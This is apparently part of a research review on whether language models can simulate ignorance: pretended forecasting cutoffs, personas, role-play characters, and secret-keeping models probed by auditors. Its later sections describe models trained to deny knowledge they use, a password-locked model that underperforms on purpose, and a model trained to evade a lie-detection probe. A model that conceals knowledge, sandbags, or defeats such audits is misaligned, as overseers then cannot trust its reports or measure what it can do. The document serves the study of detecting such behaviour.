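Forecasting can test how well a model acts as if it did not know something, because every model is ignorant of events after its cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Researchers must wait to check forecasts of future events, so some ask models about past events and tell them to use only what people knew before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this pretended ignorance with real ignorance.

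They asked nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions came before every model's cutoff, so the models had probably seen those outcomes. The other 276 outcomes came after every cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which is earlier than any of the outcomes.

Each model gave a probability p that the event would happen. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

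If the pretence worked, a model would score about the same on both groups of questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the outcomes they had seen. The instruction closed 48% of this gap, leaving about 0.07 on average. It worked best for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder for a model to ignore.

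Asking the models to write out their reasoning made little difference once the instruction was in place. The three models with extra training in reasoning had larger gaps than the other six (0.086 compared with 0.064). However, an automated check found no reference to anything after 2022 in 98.8% of their written reasoning, slightly more than the 98.2% for the other models.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It reasoned that a rough starting point might be 10% to 20%, then gave a forecast of 4%. The drop could be an ordinary adjustment. As with the restaurant recommendations, the leak is visible only in the average over many questions.

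### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap could also arise if the later questions were harder. To check this, Li and colleagues used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fall between the cutoffs they list for two of the models. DeepSeek-V3.2, which should have seen the outcomes, scored 0.136 on these questions, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, which should not have (lower is better). On questions that neither model had seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so better forecasting in general doesn't explain its lead. Each model's scores also got sharply worse at its own cutoff.

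Another check is that human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard. In the first two weeks after each question opened, the Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the earlier ones and 0.243 on the later ones.

The comparison between the two models is less decisive than it looks, partly because they come from different developers and differ in much more than their cutoffs. DeepSeek's cutoff is also unclear. Li and colleagues give it as both December 2024 and January 2025, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer states none. Tests in that paper found that DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge of financial data ends in the third quarter of 2024, as does GPT-5's. If DeepSeek's knowledge of news ends then too, it hadn't seen the outcomes either, and something else explains its better score.

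The grouping of the questions is also unclear. Under the stated rule, a question settled in late 2024 belongs to neither group, but one example of an unseen outcome is a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025. If the later group has many such questions, some models had seen their outcomes, and the real gap is probably larger than the reported one. The human scores are the better evidence that difficulty isn't the cause, because they don't depend on any model's cutoff.

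### Where the instruction works

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prompted GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B to answer as if it were an earlier date, and measured how often their answers changed to fit that date.

| Kind of question | Example, with the pretended date | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president? (2022) | 82.5% |
| Meanings of words | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | 70.0% |
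| Events that a later event changed | In what year will Tokyo hold the Olympics? (2018) | 19.2% |

Someone asked in 2018 when the Tokyo Olympics would be held would have said 2020, but the pandemic delayed them until 2021. On questions like this, the models usually answered with what actually happened, because the question doesn't mention the event they were supposed to forget.

For word meanings, an answer counted as a success if it was closer to the old meaning than the model's answer without the instruction was. Random changes would succeed about half the time, so the 70% success rate is less impressive.

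Models trained for reasoning did much better on the events that a later event had changed. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. Li and colleagues found larger gaps in reasoning models, which seems to contradict this result, but their task was different. A model that reasons can work out that nobody in 2018 knew about the pandemic and switch to the other of the two answers. Li and colleagues' task instead asks for a forecast between 0 and 1, which knowledge of the outcome can shift without appearing in the reasoning.

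Switching to the expected answer isn't evidence of ignorance either. A model could rule out 2021 because it knows the games were held that year, much as models avoid a secret PIN.

### Denials that leave the answers unchanged

Qian and colleagues measured what models say about their knowledge separately from what they can answer. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each fact, the model picked from three or four possible values, each listed twice, once with a claim to know it already and once as a prediction. They scored accuracy so that a model gained nothing by repeating last month's figure or always answering that interest rates would stay the same. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

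When told to answer as of the end of the previous month, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome in 1% of cases, down from 39%. Its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. In one case it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and "predicted" $55.51, which was correct. Llama 3.3 70B stopped claiming knowledge altogether, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often under the instruction.

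When told to act as if it did not know, GPT-5 still answered correctly on 83% of the facts from the period its knowledge covers, compared with 39% of later ones. If the two periods are equally hard to predict, a version of GPT-5 that hadn't seen the earlier outcomes would also have answered 39% of the earlier questions correctly. In that case, the average total variation distance between the two models' answers to those questions is at least 0.44.

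A developer who had used the pretending model as the comparison model would have found that GPT-5's ordinary and pretended answers differed in accuracy by only one percentage point, and might have concluded that the model revealed almost nothing. The secret influences both sets of answers, so comparing them hides most of the leak.

A developer also can't solve the problem by removing the questions a model says it can answer. When GPT-5 said it did not know a fact from the period it knew, it was still right 75% of the time. Models that never learned the later facts avoid this problem, and *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve, each trained on text up to a different year. But Qian and colleagues found that models of this kind, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than chance even on facts from before their cutoffs, so they can't yet replace a model like GPT-5 in this comparison.

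### Simulated customers who have never heard of a product

Companies and social scientists sometimes ask a language model to answer surveys as a series of invented people, called personas. If a persona has never heard of a product, its rating should not use any information the model has about that product. Nobody can check this by looking for errors, because ratings have no correct answer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, invented a twin for each real item to estimate how a persona would rate a name the model had never seen. For example, the twin of the food supplement psyllium husk was "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented name that one of the tested models claimed to recognize. The same persona then rated the real item and its twin from 1 to 7, and the twin's rating served as the estimate.

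In 96 questions put to each of two models, the personas never claimed to know a real item when told that they had never heard of it. But across five models, they rated real items with a good record an average of 0.324 points higher than the items' twins (95% range 0.243 to 0.407). They rated 72 of the 88 items higher than their twins, so a few famous products can't explain the difference.

For real items with a bad record, the average difference was only 0.077 points, which could be due to chance. This average conceals two opposite effects:

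| Items | Question about | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | Safety at home | +0.285 | −0.565 |
| Brands | Likelihood of buying | +0.505 | +0.631 |

Lee and colleagues distinguish familiarity with a name from knowledge of the item's record. They assume that familiarity raises all ratings equally and that the record moves good and bad items by the same amount in opposite directions. Half the sum of the differences for good and bad items then measures familiarity, and half the gap between those differences measures the record. For household chemicals, the results are −0.14 for familiarity and +0.43 for the record, and for brands they are +0.57 and −0.06. The personas seem to have used what the model knew about dangerous chemicals, but to have responded to brands mainly because the company existed.

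This explanation is tentative because Lee and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and because the questions changed along with the kind of item. Real names may also sound better than invented ones, even to someone who has never heard either. A survey of people who really don't know the products would help to settle this, but the study didn't include one.

### Characters who could not have heard

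A model learns about psyllium husk in training, but in games and simulations the forbidden knowledge is often in the context. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a character who knows no Spanish and is standing near two mechanics as they mention, in that language, the warehouse where someone has hidden a mirror. If a companion then wants to know what the men were talking about, the model playing the character should not be able to answer.

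Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The score is the percentage of replies that mention the scene's own hidden fact, minus the percentage that mention the twin's. A simulator that never received the hidden fact would score about 0, because it would reply to both scenes the same way.

Eleven open models with up to 40 billion parameters averaged 67 points when the character didn't know the language and 72 when the character couldn't hear. When asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the eleven correctly answered no in at least 87% of scenes.

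Most of the leading commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never scored above 1 point. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 when the character didn't speak the language, but only 3 when the model was allowed to reason for longer. Current models can therefore often keep a fact in their context out of a character's speech. But the score counts only replies that name the object or place, so it would miss the kind of leak that decoders found in lists of random numbers.

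Good behavior also depended on how the scene was written. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, the open model Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 0 to 62 points. Changing several features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21. A developer who tested only one format could easily have missed the effect of format.

Zhang then replaced each event that the character couldn't perceive with what the character could observe, such as someone speaking Japanese. In the open models, the average score fell from 60.7 points to 0, and the characters still used the information they were allowed to have. When models did the filtering themselves, they often removed permitted facts too. The use of permitted private messages fell by 41 percentage points, compared with 3 when software did the filtering. The software needs an accurate record of what each character can perceive,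 but the model that writes the reply doesn't receive the information it would otherwise have to withhold.

### Models trained to keep a secret

A developer can also train a model to use a fact while denying that it knows it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did this deliberately, so that they could test methods of elicitation on models whose secrets they knew. They made three families of models:

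- The secret-word models give hints about a word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word itself does not occur in their training data, so they had to infer it from examples of hints.
- The hidden-instruction model receives a question with an encoded instruction attached, such as one to write the answer like a telegram. It follows the instruction but won't reveal what it says.
- The gender models answer questions as if they know whether the user is a man or a woman, and deny knowing this when asked.

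Cywiński and colleagues first confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For example, when prompted to hint at any word, the secret-word models gave hints about the secret one.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the results of one elicitation method.

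Some methods use only text. The auditor can write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. The auditor can also let the model write the user's next message, since the model was trained to keep secrets mainly in its own replies. A third method is to fill the context with examples of an assistant giving away secrets.

Other methods need access to the model's internals. One identifies the words the model is closest to producing partway through its computation. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activations into features that people can describe.

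The table shows the results when the user asked for the secret directly. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the hidden instruction, where they are scores out of 100 for the closest of five guesses.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender (chance is 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| The model's continuation of a reply the auditor began | 4 | 96 | 95 |
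| A user's message written by the model | 7 | 97 | 98 |
| A reply after many examples of revealed secrets | 2 | 18 | 56 |
| Words read from the model's internals | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Descriptions of internal features | 1 | 26 | 87 |

No method worked well on the secret word, even though the models demonstrably knew it. Cywiński and colleagues give two likely reasons. The first is that training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the text methods worked noticeably better at eliciting it in another language. The second is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which may leave little trace of it in the model's internals.

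The auditor did much better when the model gave ordinary hints. It guessed the word 42% of the time from the hints alone, and between 62% and 85% of the time when it also had information from the model's internals. The same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned the secret, lowered the success rate below 42%. The original model serves as a comparison model, so this is good evidence that the information came from the secret and not from the auditor's guesswork.

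The results of methods that read a model's internals also depend on how researchers train the model. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secret left such strong traces in the internals that these methods looked unrealistically effective on the secret word.

### Facts that censored models still know

Some of the same researchers used models with real secrets in a follow-up, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). Several open models from Chinese developers often refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or say false things about them. The researchers wrote 90 questions on such subjects and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include.

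In ten ordinary answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of their two main test models, gave 26% of these facts. After the researchers trained it on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it gave 73%. This training couldn't have taught it the facts, so the model must already have contained them.

Letting the model write the user's message had been the best method for all three kinds of artificial secret, but it made this model and the larger Qwen3-32B less honest. An auditor who tried only that method might have concluded that the models knew very little. None of the methods removed all the false answers.

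### What a failed search can miss

A model fails the simulator condition if an auditor recovers a fact from it that is too specific to guess and that neither the questions nor the method supplied. The model must have retained that fact.

A failed attempt proves much less, because it tests only one method. If 100 independent attempts with one method all fail, that method's success rate is probably below 3%, but another method could still succeed every time. With the gender models, the auditor did little better than chance after many examples of revealed secrets, but was almost always right after reading a message the model had written as the user.

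A test closer to the definition compares the outputs of a model that is hiding something with those of one that isn't. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to tell the two apart using short stories unrelated to the hidden subject. With models of about 8 to 12 billion parameters, the classifiers were right 98% of the time when the model had been further trained to hide the subject, and at most 73% of the time (chance is 50%) when it was only instructed to hide it.

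For instructed models with 70 billion parameters or more, the classifiers did no better than chance. This doesn't show that large models leave no trace, because the classifiers gave the same answer for every story and may have failed to learn the task. Holtzman and West did find traces of secret words in stories by large models, although their guesser had the advantage of being given the word to look for.

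An auditor with access to a model's internals can check whether it recognizes the correct answer without relying on the answer it gives. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question and reads from its internal values which option it recognizes as correct.

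In eight models told to give wrong answers, this method found the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. For questions that the models really couldn't answer, the rate was 28% to 40%. The method also worked on models trained to underperform, including one that answers properly only when given a password.

RMU, the unlearning method published with the WMDP test, lowered the rate for one model from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers it had never known. Dingeto takes this as a sign that the knowledge is gone, but RMU failed Deeb and Roger's retraining test. Both results can hold if RMU leaves the knowledge in the weights but keeps it out of the internal values that Dingeto reads.

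Dingeto's method can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. The simulator condition treats the two alike, so this isn't a weakness under that condition. But Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the method. The success rate fell to the level for unknown questions, although the model could still answer 71% of the questions correctly when given a trigger.
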